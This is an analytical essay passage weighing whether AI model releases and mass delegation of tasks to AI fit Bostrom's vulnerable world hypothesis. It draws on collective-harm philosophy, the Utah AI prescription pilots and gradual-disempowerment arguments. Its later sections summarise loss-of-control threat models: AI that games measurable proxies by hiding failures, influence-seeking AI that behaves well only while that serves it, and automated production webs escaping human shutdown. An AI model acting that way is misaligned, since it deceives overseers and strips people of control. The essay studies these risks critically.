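Imposing a very small risk can still be wrong. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, imagines someone who picks one of 100,000 revolvers, only one of which is loaded, and fires it at another person for fun. This is clearly wrong, even though the victim almost certainly survives.

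Stefánsson's *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* defends the view that risk can be harmful. In an example of Rowe's that he discusses, a machine draws one of 20 lottery balls and shoots an unsuspecting man if it draws number 13. If a perfect predictor knew that number 13 wouldn't come up, the man's guardian would have no reason to pay to remove the risk. Stefánsson replies that in that case the man faced no objective risk, which he defines as the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows all the relevant facts. If that reasoner would still be unsure, the risk can harm the man by making him less safe.

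By Stefánsson's definition, the 100 releases that depend on one shared unknown may do no damage. The safety method already either works or doesn't, even if nobody knows which. An ideally informed reasoner would put the risk at either zero or close to 100 per cent, so the 0.5 per cent reflects only people's ignorance.

This dispute matters for blame and compensation, but less for Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns whether civilization will be devastated. In applying the hypothesis, it is reasonable to count a slight chance of disaster as slight damage. The condition that all the chances together make devastation "extremely likely" is harder to meet.

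### Is 39 per cent enough?

Bostrom doesn't give a figure for "extremely likely", but he also writes that, under the hypothesis, civilization "almost certainly" gets destroyed. A 39 per cent chance doesn't fit either description, and a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere falls much further short. His nuclear example makes most sense as an illustration of the kind of incentive found in Type-2a. Whether such incentives make the world vulnerable depends on how many gambles of this kind people would take.

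Bostrom relies on small chances adding up. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, any one person would be very unlikely to use one, but among billions of people, hundreds probably would. He also notes that if actors each have some independent chance of doing something, the probability that at least one does it approaches 1 as their number grows.

But repeated risks don't always add up to near certainty. If the first release has a 0.5 per cent risk and each later one is 2 per cent less risky than the one before, the total never exceeds about 22 per cent, no matter how many follow. A vulnerability can also close, as the one created by easy nuclear weapons would if people found an affordable way to prevent unacceptable damage from them. Similarly, if the danger from AI ended after 100 releases, the world would have taken a terrible gamble, but it wouldn't have had a Type-2b vulnerability in the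 strict sense.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warns that cumulative risks can be misleading because people today control only a small part of them. Humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving another billion years. The 95 per cent figure for 598 releases likewise assumes that the risk stays the same from one release to the next. Bostrom's hypothesis concerns what happens if the world order doesn't change, but even then safety research could make later releases less dangerous.

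### Is expected harm what matters?

Someone who wants to count AI racing as Type-2b could reply that devastation doesn't have to be nearly certain to be worth preventing. A 39 per cent chance of losing half of world output has an expected cost of about 20 per cent of output, more than was lost in the Great Depression. Governments would have good reason to prevent this whether or not it counted as Type-2b.

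Considering expected harm also keeps us from ignoring risks just because each one is tiny. In another of Smith's examples, a man dumps a chemical into a river and gives each of a million people downstream an independent one-in-a-million chance of harm. The chance that at least one person is harmed is almost two in three. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that if each local community ignores a risk because it is small there, the population as a whole can end up accepting an almost certain death. Looking at the whole population over time would avoid this mistake, but regulators can't foresee every other risk that people will face.

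AI developers run into the same problem when they consider only the risk their own model adds to what already exists. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) acknowledges that this approach may allow danger to increase gradually through "risk creep". The forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so each one's share of the risk should be only 3 to 10 times smaller than the total. A reduction of that size is unlikely to make an unacceptable risk of extinction acceptable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favors a cap on risk, but if the cap applied to each company separately, the total could rise as more companies joined the race.

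But a high expected harm doesn't mean that devastation is extremely likely. Losing 20 per cent of output for certain is about the same expected loss as a 39 per cent chance of losing half, yet the 20 per cent loss falls well short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

It also makes a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe look substantial. If the catastrophe would kill 1.2 billion people, the expected toll of each release is 6 million deaths. In Bostrom's stylized example about income, each person who takes the harmful action accounts for 0.3 deaths. A release with a risk of about one in 4 billion would match that, and at that risk it would take some 12 billion independent releases to reach a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe. Frontier labs will never release that many models, but people and firms could easily hand that many tasks to AI systems.

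## Does handing one more task to an AI system do any harm?

Delegating one more task to an AI system usually does no identifiable harm. It may still do a little, by adding to the harm other people suffer or by raising the chance that total delegation passes a dangerous level. Whether it does depends on how harm grows with the total amount of delegation, which is much less clear than how harm grows with the amount of fuel burned.

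### Private benefit and external cost

A private benefit goes to the person or firm that acts, while an external cost falls on somebody else. The private benefits of delegation are easy to find. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them, from booking travel to suggesting a diagnosis. People were keener to automate a task if they trusted the agent, had already used AI for that task or expected to save money, and less keen if they expected to lose some personal fulfillment. All of these reasons concern only the user.

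The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) points out that an act can benefit the person who does it and still have bad results overall, if the harm outweighs the good. Someone who burns gasoline gets to work on time, but the carbon dioxide still warms the planet. So the popularity of AI services doesn't show that using them is harmless.

But an external cost doesn't make an act bad on balance either. If delegating a task saves a firm $10 and costs other people $1, the world is $9 better off, and a billion such acts would make it richer still. Bostrom's economic threshold is a fall in world GDP, and GDP would include much of what the users gained. Delegation could therefore reach that threshold only if its external costs grew to far exceed its private benefits. His other threshold is a number of deaths, which savings can't offset.

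### Acne prescriptions in Utah

The harm that a single step does to outsiders can be hard to find. In a pilot that began in Utah on October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health lets an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne, not just renewals. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), patients pay $4.99 a month, fill in a questionnaire, scan their faces and get a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

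The AI has little freedom. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can prescribe only topical treatments, such as creams, and only to adults whose acne isn't severe. It must choose from treatment pathways that people approved in advance.

Physician review loosens as the number of patients grows. The table follows the company's description, as quoted by ABC News.

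| Patients | Who issues the prescription | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | The AI, after physicians approve | Two physicians check every prescription beforehand |
| Up to 500 | The AI alone | One physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Later patients | The AI alone | A physician checks a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every side effect or escalation |

Before each reduction in oversight, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95 per cent of the time, no patient may have had a serious adverse event, and the state must approve in writing. Accounts of the details vary. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews followed by weekly samples, while KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes a middle stage that covers roughly 500 patients after the first 100.

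For the first 100 patients, delegation causes almost no harm to others. Two physicians can stop a bad prescription before it reaches anyone, so the AI only prepares decisions that they still make.

After that, a wrong prescription can reach a patient before a physician sees it. Most of the harm falls on the patient, who agreed to take part and avoided a trip to the doctor. Other people could suffer if the approved list includes antibiotic creams, because careless prescribing helps resistant bacteria spread. But doctors prescribe carelessly too, so the AI adds to resistance only if it prescribes carelessly more often than they do, or if its convenience leads many more people to use such creams.

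Once the 10 per cent sample begins, no physician looks at most of the prescriptions. If the AI makes the same mistake with five patients in a month, the sample will miss all five about 59 per cent of the time. With 20 patients, it will miss them all 12 per cent of the time. A physician still sees every reported side effect, so unnoticed mistakes are likely to be mild, such as a cream that doesn't work. A single acne app does only tiny harm to others, because doctors and regulators learn slightly less about how the AI fails and doctors get slightly less practice with ordinary cases.

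The pilot may also make it easier to delegate other medical decisions. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that he hopes to lower the minimum age to 13 and sees promise in radiology and in treating influenza and urinary tract infections. The company is also exploring birth control. A precedent is harmful only if what follows is harmful, and regulators could instead learn from a well-run pilot how to recognize a bad system.

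An earlier pilot in Utah did clearer harm to an institution. In January, the state allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it learned of the agreement only afterwards. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that 11 board members asked the state to halt the program, citing side effects and drug interactions, and that none of the five AI specialists who oversee it is a doctor.

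A state that bypasses its licensing board weakens a protection for all patients, including those who never use the app. But this harm came from how officials approved the pilot, not from any renewal the AI made. Utah's AI office says it included board members in developing the Nolla pilot.

### Three ways harm could grow

Each task handed to an AI system might do the same small amount of harm. If every antibiotic prescription written by an AI added equally to resistance, the billionth would do as much damage as the first. A regulator could then measure the harm per prescription in a small pilot and multiply by the number of prescriptions to estimate the total.

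Harm could also begin only at a threshold. Suppose a health system can survive a failure of its AI as long as enough practiced doctors remain to take over. Handing over more cases then does no harm until too few remain, and a pilot with a few hundred patients can't show how many are enough.

Finally, harm could come from interaction between sectors. In a hypothetical example, 100 clinics can let AI write prescriptions and 100 pharmacies can let AI check them. Every clinic sends patients to every pharmacy. A mistake causes harm only if AI handles both steps, because otherwise a person catches it. Each pairing of an automated clinic with an automated pharmacy harms patients by 0.01, while each clinic or pharmacy gains 0.3 by delegating.

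When one more clinic delegates to AI, patients lose 0.1 if 10 pharmacies have already delegated and 0.9 if 90 have. The clinic's delegation does net good in the first case and net harm in the second, although its AI is no worse. If all the clinics and pharmacies delegate, they together gain 60 and patients lose 100. If only the clinics delegate, they gain 30 and patients lose nothing.

A regulator who examined one clinic's AI on its own would miss this. It would also be hard to say how much damage each delegation had done. Once everyone has delegated, any one clinic or pharmacy could spare patients a loss of 1 by going back to human work. Adding up these losses for all 200 clinics and pharmacies gives 200, which is twice the real loss, because every harmful pairing is counted once for each of its two members.

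### A threshold with a thousand firms

The threshold case is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that each act does slight damage. Suppose 1,000 firms can each gain 1 by delegating a task, but every firm loses 5 if more than 600 of them delegate. If they all delegate, each ends up 4 worse off, but if exactly 600 do, those 600 each gain 1 and nobody loses anything.

One firm's decision pushes the total past the threshold only if exactly 600 of the others delegate. A firm that has no idea how many others will delegate can treat every number from 0 to 999 as equally likely, so its chance of being decisive is 1 in 1,000. The expected harm from its delegating is therefore 5,000 ÷ 1,000 = 5. The firm bears a thousandth of that, or 0.005, and gains 1, so it delegates, and every other firm in the same position has the same reason to.

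By this calculation, delegating does more harm than good, because the expected harm is 5 and the gain is 1. But the result depends on what the firm believes about the other firms. The last three rows of the table assume that the other firms decide independently.

| The firm's belief about the other 999 | Chance of the loss if it delegates | Chance that it tips the total | Expected cost of its act |
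|---|---|---|---|
| Any number is equally likely to delegate | 40% | 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
| Each has a 50% chance of delegating | Almost 0% | Below 1 in a billion | Almost 0 |
| Each has a 60% chance of delegating | 50% | 1 in 39 | 129 |
| Each has a 70% chance of delegating | Almost 100% | Below 1 in a billion | Almost 0 |

In the last row, disaster is practically certain, yet each firm's act does almost no expected harm. Even a firm that cared about everyone's losses as much as its own would have no reason to abstain. The acts can therefore be devastating together without each being even slightly damaging, if damage means the difference that one act is expected to make.

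Real firms are probably closer to the first row. They don't know one another's plans well, and for most kinds of delegation nobody knows whether there is a threshold or where it would be. A firm that was certain all the others would delegate, but thought the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 999 firms, would also have a 1 in 1,000 chance of pushing the total past it.

### Can an act be harmful if it makes no difference?

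Philosophers have argued about such cases since Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described the Harmless Torturers. At first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes the pain noticeably worse, but by the end it is severe. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims end up in the same pain, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse, so, as the New Statesman notes, a prosecutor can no longer argue that each torturer did this to one victim.

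Parfit thinks the torturers act just as wrongly as before. He argues that even if an act harms nobody by itself, it can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He also takes seriously the idea that pain can get worse by less than anyone can notice, in which case each torturer does a tiny harm to a thousand people. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raises the same question about the many people whom the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak are said to have harmed slightly and imperceptibly.

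Kagan denies that acts that each make no difference can add up to harm. If a victim reports no pain at the start and severe pain after the torturers have made a thousand turns, the report must change at some turn, and the torturer who made that turn triggered the change. Any of the torturers might be that person, so each act has an expected harm.

His example is a butcher who orders 25 more chickens whenever customers have bought 25. A customer who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so on average the purchase causes the butcher to order one extra chicken. The same reasoning gives the figure of 5 for the uninformed firm.

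In *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), a reply to Kagan, Julia Nefsky argues that some harms have no sharp starting point, just as no single added grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. A victim's answers have to change somewhere, but that doesn't prove that the suffering changed at that turn. If no act makes a difference, we can't calculate an act's expected harm from a small chance that it causes a large one. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* goes further and suggests that there may be no fact of the matter about whether a given total is harmful.

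Some harms from delegation could occur without any single handover causing them. A dermatologist who hands acne patients over to an AI could lose the skill of treating acne, though probably no single patient's transfer would cause the loss. There may also be no single task whose handover would end people's control of their institutions.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, makes a different objection to Kagan's argument, which is that one act's expected effect can be far smaller than the average effect of all the acts, even if the threshold is sharp. For example, supply chains have slack, so a shop may throw away an unsold chicken and order as many as before. The firms that expect half or 70 per cent of the others to delegate are in a similar position, because they have good reason to think the total isn't near the threshold.

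Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues in *It's Not My Fault* (2005) that a single drive in a gas-guzzling car, taken just for fun, is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming. He finds no moral principle that shows the drive to be wrong.

Sinnott-Armstrong contrasts the Sunday driver with someone who helps five others push a car with a passenger locked inside off a cliff, when three people would have been enough. That person's push isn't necessary either, but it counts as a cause of the death, partly because the person means to do harm. Neither the driver nor a clinic that lets an AI prescribe acne cream means to do harm. Sinnott-Armstrong still regards global warming as a grave problem, and he thinks governments have a duty to deal with it and individuals should press them to do so.

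Kagan's view most directly supports calling delegation slightly damaging. If a dangerous level exists and nobody knows where it is, delegating one more task does a small expected harm, even if it almost certainly changes nothing. This fits the vulnerable world hypothesis, which already counts a chance of disaster as harm. Budolfson's objection matters most when people have good evidence that they are far from the dangerous level, and people delegating tasks to AI rarely do.

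Parfit's view is more useful where the harm has no sharp starting point, and Bostrom's wording allows for it. He introduces his definition of Type-2b by describing an action that "contributes slightly" to a problem that becomes devastating. An act can contribute to a harmful total without making a measurable difference. Nefsky herself defends a similar idea about good outcomes in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference*.

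Sinnott-Armstrong would probably not call a single delegation damaging at all. But his argument, like the dispute over whether pure risk is a harm, is more relevant to blame than to Bostrom's hypothesis.

### Could delegation do good at every level?

All of these philosophers start from a total that everyone agrees is harmful, such as severe pain or a warmer planet. People still dispute whether the total effect of delegating to AI is harmful. Delegation might continue to do net good however far it went, in which case handing over one more task would not be damaging in any sense.

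The Utah pilot may have external benefits as well as harms. Fadul argues that dermatologists who see fewer simple acne cases could spend more time on melanoma, which would help patients who never use the app. ASCO AI in Oncology notes that about one in three Americans live in a "health-care desert". For some of them, the alternative to an AI prescription may be no treatment.

There is little evidence so far. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its AI's treatment recommendations in real cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and that physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own, though Utah has begun an independent review.

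High agreement with doctors shows that an AI prescribes much as they do, but not that patients or the public are better off. A clean safety record would also be weak evidence, as it is for model releases. If 500 patients had no serious adverse events, that would rule out only a risk above about 0.6 per cent, and acne creams probably carry a far lower risk than that, whoever prescribes them.

Each way the harm could grow needs a different test. To look for a fixed harm, researchers could randomly offer the app to some people and not others, then compare the two groups' health, including the health of people who would otherwise have gone untreated. They would also have to measure effects on everyone else, such as changes in waiting times and antibiotic resistance.

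A health system could look for a threshold by switching its AI off for a week to see whether doctors could cope, then repeating the test as delegation grew. Testers could also plant a faulty prescription where the clinic, the pharmacy and the insurer all use AI, and check for interaction by seeing whether anyone caught it.

Passing these tests would show that delegation does net good at the levels people have already reached. It couldn't prove the same for higher levels, although a long series of passes with no sign of rising harm would make it more believable. Keeping people able to step in would limit the harm if the tests missed something. Wheeler and colleagues found that many people want this anyway, and were often happy for AI to do most of a task as long as a person stayed involved or had the final say.

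Utah's monitoring is narrower than these tests. The director of its AI office, Zach Boyd, told KSL that Nolla's monthly reports cover things such as the number of patients it has served and any outcomes it has observed. These reports may reveal harm to the app's users, but they wouldn't show whether dermatologists were losing practice or whether the local pharmacy had also stopped checking.

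## How could many separate acts of delegation end human control?

Delegation could end human control if economies and governments serve people mainly because they need people, and AI removes that need. Each handover could make sense to the firm or ministry that made it, and the result could happen without anyone wanting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It describes a slow loss of influence, rather than the sudden takeover in most accounts of AI catastrophe.

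### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well something satisfies what people want, and they apply the word to whole economies as well as to AI systems. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems now give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also rely on human labor and thought, which keeps them aligned implicitly.
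3. If the systems rely less on people, both influences weaken and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some conduct that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, and may even be unable to keep themselves alive.

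A government that treats its taxpayers, soldiers and clerks badly enough stops functioning, regardless of its constitution. People rarely notice this protection because every society so far has had it.

Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens, are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a government needs its people less. They tend to give their citizens less say. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, so strong institutions can survive when a state has less need for taxes. But Norway still needs its people to run its hospitals, courts and army, and advanced AI might remove that need too.

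### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and pay for labor has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Businesses produce what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person has to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually make that decision too, and do nearly all other mental work better and more cheaply than people. Wages would then no longer be households' main source of income.

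This could happen faster if people expect automation. Students have less reason to train for a job that AI may soon do, and firms have less reason to teach them, so fewer people can do the work without AI. Employers also pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, but face few such costs for AI.

Warning signs could come late. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before it is complete.

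The resulting disempowerment could be relative, meaning people remain well off but direct a shrinking share of the economy. It could also be absolute, meaning they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Suppose world output grows tenfold while people's share of all spending falls from 100 to 20 per cent. They can buy twice as much as before, but four-fifths of output now goes to somebody or something else. If their share falls to 2 per cent, they can buy only a fifth as much as before, even though output is still ten times higher.

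Human ownership of AI systems may not preserve human control. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners could closely oversee so much fast and complex activity. They also cite an argument that ownership alone doesn't preserve power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats, for example, were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. If owners did keep control, a small group would be in charge, which is a different problem.

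### Culture and the state

Culture here includes beliefs, customs and values as well as art. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which has limited how much harm they can do, because a belief that ruins the community that holds it tends to disappear with that community. If AI systems create, recommend and discuss most content, harmful ideas could survive without a healthy human community to spread them.

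A small example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and models from other companies later took on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm. The cultural part of the argument is the most speculative, since destructive ideologies have so far done terrible damage entirely through people.

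The argument is stronger for governments. They need citizens' taxes, which has encouraged them to build schools and extend political rights. Suppose a government gets 90 per cent of its revenue from citizens' work and spending and 10 per cent from AI companies. A policy that makes citizens a fifth less productive, such as neglecting schools, costs it 18 per cent of its revenue. If citizens provided only 10 per cent of revenue, the same policy would cost it 2 per cent.

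Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a dictator has to keep enough of them loyal. Automated forces might not refuse, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it starts. Human officials also use discretion when a rule would be cruel or absurd in a particular case. If AI systems draft, interpret and apply the law, people may be unable to understand or challenge it.

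The table summarizes how each system could change.

| | What it needs from people now | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers and customers | People prosper but direct little of what the economy does | People can't afford necessities |
| Culture | Creators and audiences | Human art flourishes at the margins of a mostly AI-made culture | AI-made culture manipulates people or becomes incomprehensible to them |
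| State | Taxpayers, soldiers and officials | Elections continue, but AI systems shape and carry out policy | The state ignores or suppresses its citizens |

### Could one system rescue another?

A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would shift the burden onto the state. Citizens would then live on payments from a government that no longer relied on them for revenue.

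Other remedies have similar weaknesses. Laws against manipulative AI content would give governments more control over what people read and hear. More direct democracy would leave the state more exposed to whatever was manipulating public opinion. Companies could also use their growing profits to lobby against limits on AI, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing politicians and the public.

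None of this shows that the remedies would fail. Pensioners in many democracies live largely on public money and remain politically powerful because they vote. But their society still needs their children's work and taxes, so their example doesn't show what would happen if it needed no one's work or taxes.

### Can anyone afford to refuse?

Firms that insist on human oversight may be slower and more expensive than their rivals. Suppose firms making up 10 per cent of an industry hand their decisions to AI and grow by 10 per cent a year, while the rest keep people in charge and grow by 5 per cent. Even if no firm changes its approach, the automated firms will make up 53 per cent of the industry after 50 years and 92 per cent after 100.

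In Bostrom's stylized example about income, disaster requires half of humanity to give in to temptation, but with delegation to AI, a small minority of firms is enough if delegating lets them outgrow the rest. This assumes that oversight only slows a firm down. If AI systems make expensive mistakes that people would catch, firms that keep human oversight may grow faster.

Governments face similar pressure from other governments. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if only some countries accept slower growth to preserve human influence, the countries whose people have the least power could end up with the strongest economies. Rulers also have a domestic reason to automate, because AI systems don't take bribes or build their own power bases as officials sometimes do.

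Armed forces may find it hardest to resist delegating to AI, since being slower could mean defeat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will inevitably conclude that AI should replace human operators, and that oversight will become impractical as operations grow more complex. It proposes that each country insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. A slower enemy is easier to beat, and a country is also safer if the other side's officers can question a false alarm, as officers did during the Cold War.

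### Earlier versions of the argument

Several writers had already described how people might lose control without a sudden takeover. In *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), the loss of control begins because machine learning is much better at pursuing goals that people can measure. A police force might use it to reduce reported crime, which is easier to measure than actual crime. At first both fall, but later the system also lowers reported crime by discouraging complaints and hiding failures.

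People notice problems and correct them for a while, until the corrections become too complicated to manage without AI. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". Meanwhile, people get richer, and educated observers honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong.

He also describes a "bang". Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while doing so serves them. Once society depends on many such systems, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could set off a chain of failures from which it can't recover.

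*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story about companies that automate their management because their rivals are doing so. The automated companies begin trading mostly with one another and form a "production web" that no longer needs anyone outside it. Goods become cheap and plentiful, so nobody can prove in court that the companies have done harm. By the time people understand the danger, they depend on the web too much to shut it down, and it gradually uses up the farmland, water and air that people need.

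Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of being left behind, and it ends the same way each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than one person's. Likewise, shutting down one company wouldn't stop the production web, because competition would lead another to take its place.

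In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) expects a series of separate harms that weaken society until a shock breaks it. In her scenario, set in 2040, AI has spread so much false content that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these problems, but together they leave it too fragile to absorb another modest shock.

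These accounts differ on what has to go wrong. In Kasirzadeh's, much of the harm comes from crime, terrorism and other deliberate misuse rather than ordinary delegation. Christiano's depends on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The accounts by Critch and by Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on competition, which could displace people even if each system did roughly what its owner asked. These two accounts therefore resemble Type-2b most closely.

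Kasirzadeh expects a collapse that everyone would notice, but in Christiano's "whimper" scenario and in relative disempowerment, there might never be a day when anyone could say that humans had lost control.

### Wouldn't people resist?

The sociological objection is that people fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. He argues that society in their scenarios slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

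History suggests that some people would resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rural rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, writers in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI and demanded protective rules. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled, which may help them organize. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and a resistance movement of people who have lost jobs or independence.

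He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's protections for workers might soften the shock, and the Chinese government could restrict AI for its own reasons. Fear of advanced AI might even change how it develops before it arrives, an effect he calls a "social singularity". In that case, predictions of disempowerment could help prevent it.

Supporters of the gradual accounts can reply that resistance often fails. The Luddites, for example, had only a short-lived direct effect. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but thinks they will be poorly aimed and that countries that hold back will fall behind economically and militarily. *Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that people may not feel they are losing anything, and so may not resist, because a culture shaped by AI would also shape what they want. This is possible but hard to test, since people's contentment would count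 as evidence of the problem.

Jedlička concedes that authorities might crush a revolt and become stronger, and that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before any unrest broke out. He also accepts that humanity could permanently lose control of an AI more intelligent than people.

His objection gives a reason to think a steady loss of human control is less likely, which matters because Bostrom's hypothesis requires devastation to be extremely likely by default. But a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and an army can refuse to attack protesters only while it consists of people. Resistance could succeed early on but might be hopeless once delegation has removed both kinds of leverage.

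### Would slow adoption keep people in control?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organizations can change. For example, AI might discover drugs quickly, but clinical trials would still take years. Two of them compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

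They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. In one of their tests, AI agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. If that gap persists, people will still be needed for much of the work that institutions depend on.

The argument about gradual change doesn't depend on a sudden leap in what AI can do, so slow adoption doesn't refute it. Slow adoption helps mainly by giving people time to respond. Voters can see what happened in the first ministries to automate, and unions can bargain before their members become dispensable. But people may also get used to each step and judge the next one against it.

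Kapoor and colleagues want to reduce some delays, such as those in drug testing, and they criticize resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. That is reasonable, since a commuter who stops driving loses no influence over the state. Other delays exist because a judge, a doctor or an elected council has to agree. Removing those would reduce the dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues think keeps institutions aligned.

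They see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and making AI systems pursue the right goals as only one of several defenses. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defense. It would help most against Kasirzadeh's scenario, because a more resilient society could survive the final shock. It would help less against relative disempowerment, because that might involve no shock.

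### Would obedient AI solve the problem?

If AI systems reliably did what people wanted, people could tell them to stop taking over. Christiano presents the two failures he describes as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", which suggests that solving it would remove much of the danger. But Kulveit and colleagues think society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system followed its instructions.

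Suppose an AI manager consults its company's board before every major decision. Rival companies let their managers act without asking, and win contracts by answering faster. The board tells its manager to consult it less. The manager warns that it will sometimes choose wrongly, then obeys. Every board might prefer a world in which all of them were consulted, but a board that insists on it alone will lose contracts to its rivals. The boards are in the same prisoner's dilemma as the two labs that both gave up their safety margins.

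The example doesn't explain why the board would lose control for good. A loyal manager would still pay out profits when shareholders asked, and would warn the board if the company was helping to cause a disaster. Managers of rival companies could negotiate an agreement to slow down. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with fast-moving competition. Obedient AI would therefore make the problem easier to solve if people used it for that purpose early enough.

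It matters whom the AI obeys. A system loyal to a company's shareholders has no duty to the workers it replaces, and one loyal to a dictator may be worse than one that sometimes refuses orders. Small imperfections in each handover could also add up. If each of 10,000 successive handovers preserved 99.99 per cent of people's remaining influence, about 37 per cent would be left.

A different reply is that people don't need to control AI systems directly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without controlling the systems. Clients keep this kind of control when they hire lawyers whose work they don't understand, because they can set the goal and hire somebody else. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone doesn't establish disempowerment, because people may keep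 the right to decide, the ability to replace a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

How easily humans could take work back from AI is a better measure of lost control than how many tasks AI performs. A ministry that could return to human staff within a month has lost little control, even if it has automated most of its work. It may lose much more by automating fewer tasks if it dismisses everyone who knows how to do them.

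### How well does it fit Type-2b?

Gradual disempowerment easily meets the first two of the five conditions. Millions of firms and billions of people can delegate tasks to AI, and they do it to save money, time or effort. Loneliness is another ordinary reason, since AI companions offer patience and affection that many people can't find elsewhere. Military automation is the exception and is closer to Type-2a, because a few powerful states make those decisions and a single automated arsenal could be devastating.

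Each act of delegation plausibly does slight damage, but this is unproven, for the same reasons that apply to a single delegated task. Kulveit and colleagues strengthen the case by arguing that each handover could reduce an institution's need for people. They don't show how much of that need institutions can lose before they stop serving anyone.

The semi-anarchic default condition also fits, but only in part. Weak global governance explains why a country that protects human influence might fall behind, but limited preventive policing fits less well. A government whose AI can predict and prevent unrest would have much stronger policing than any state has now, yet its citizens would have less power than ever. Some of the capabilities Bostrom considers as a way out of the semi-anarchic condition could therefore make disempowerment worse.

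### Losing control while output rises

The remaining condition, devastation in sum, is the hardest to meet, because Bostrom's benchmarks are mass death and a deep, lasting fall in world GDP. In relative disempowerment, nobody has to die, and GDP could grow faster than ever. Even in absolute disempowerment, GDP might rise while people starved, because it would include what AI-run businesses produced for one another.

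| Outcome | Meets Bostrom's benchmarks for devastation? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| People prosper without control, but could regain it | No | No |
| People prosper without control, permanently | No | Possibly |
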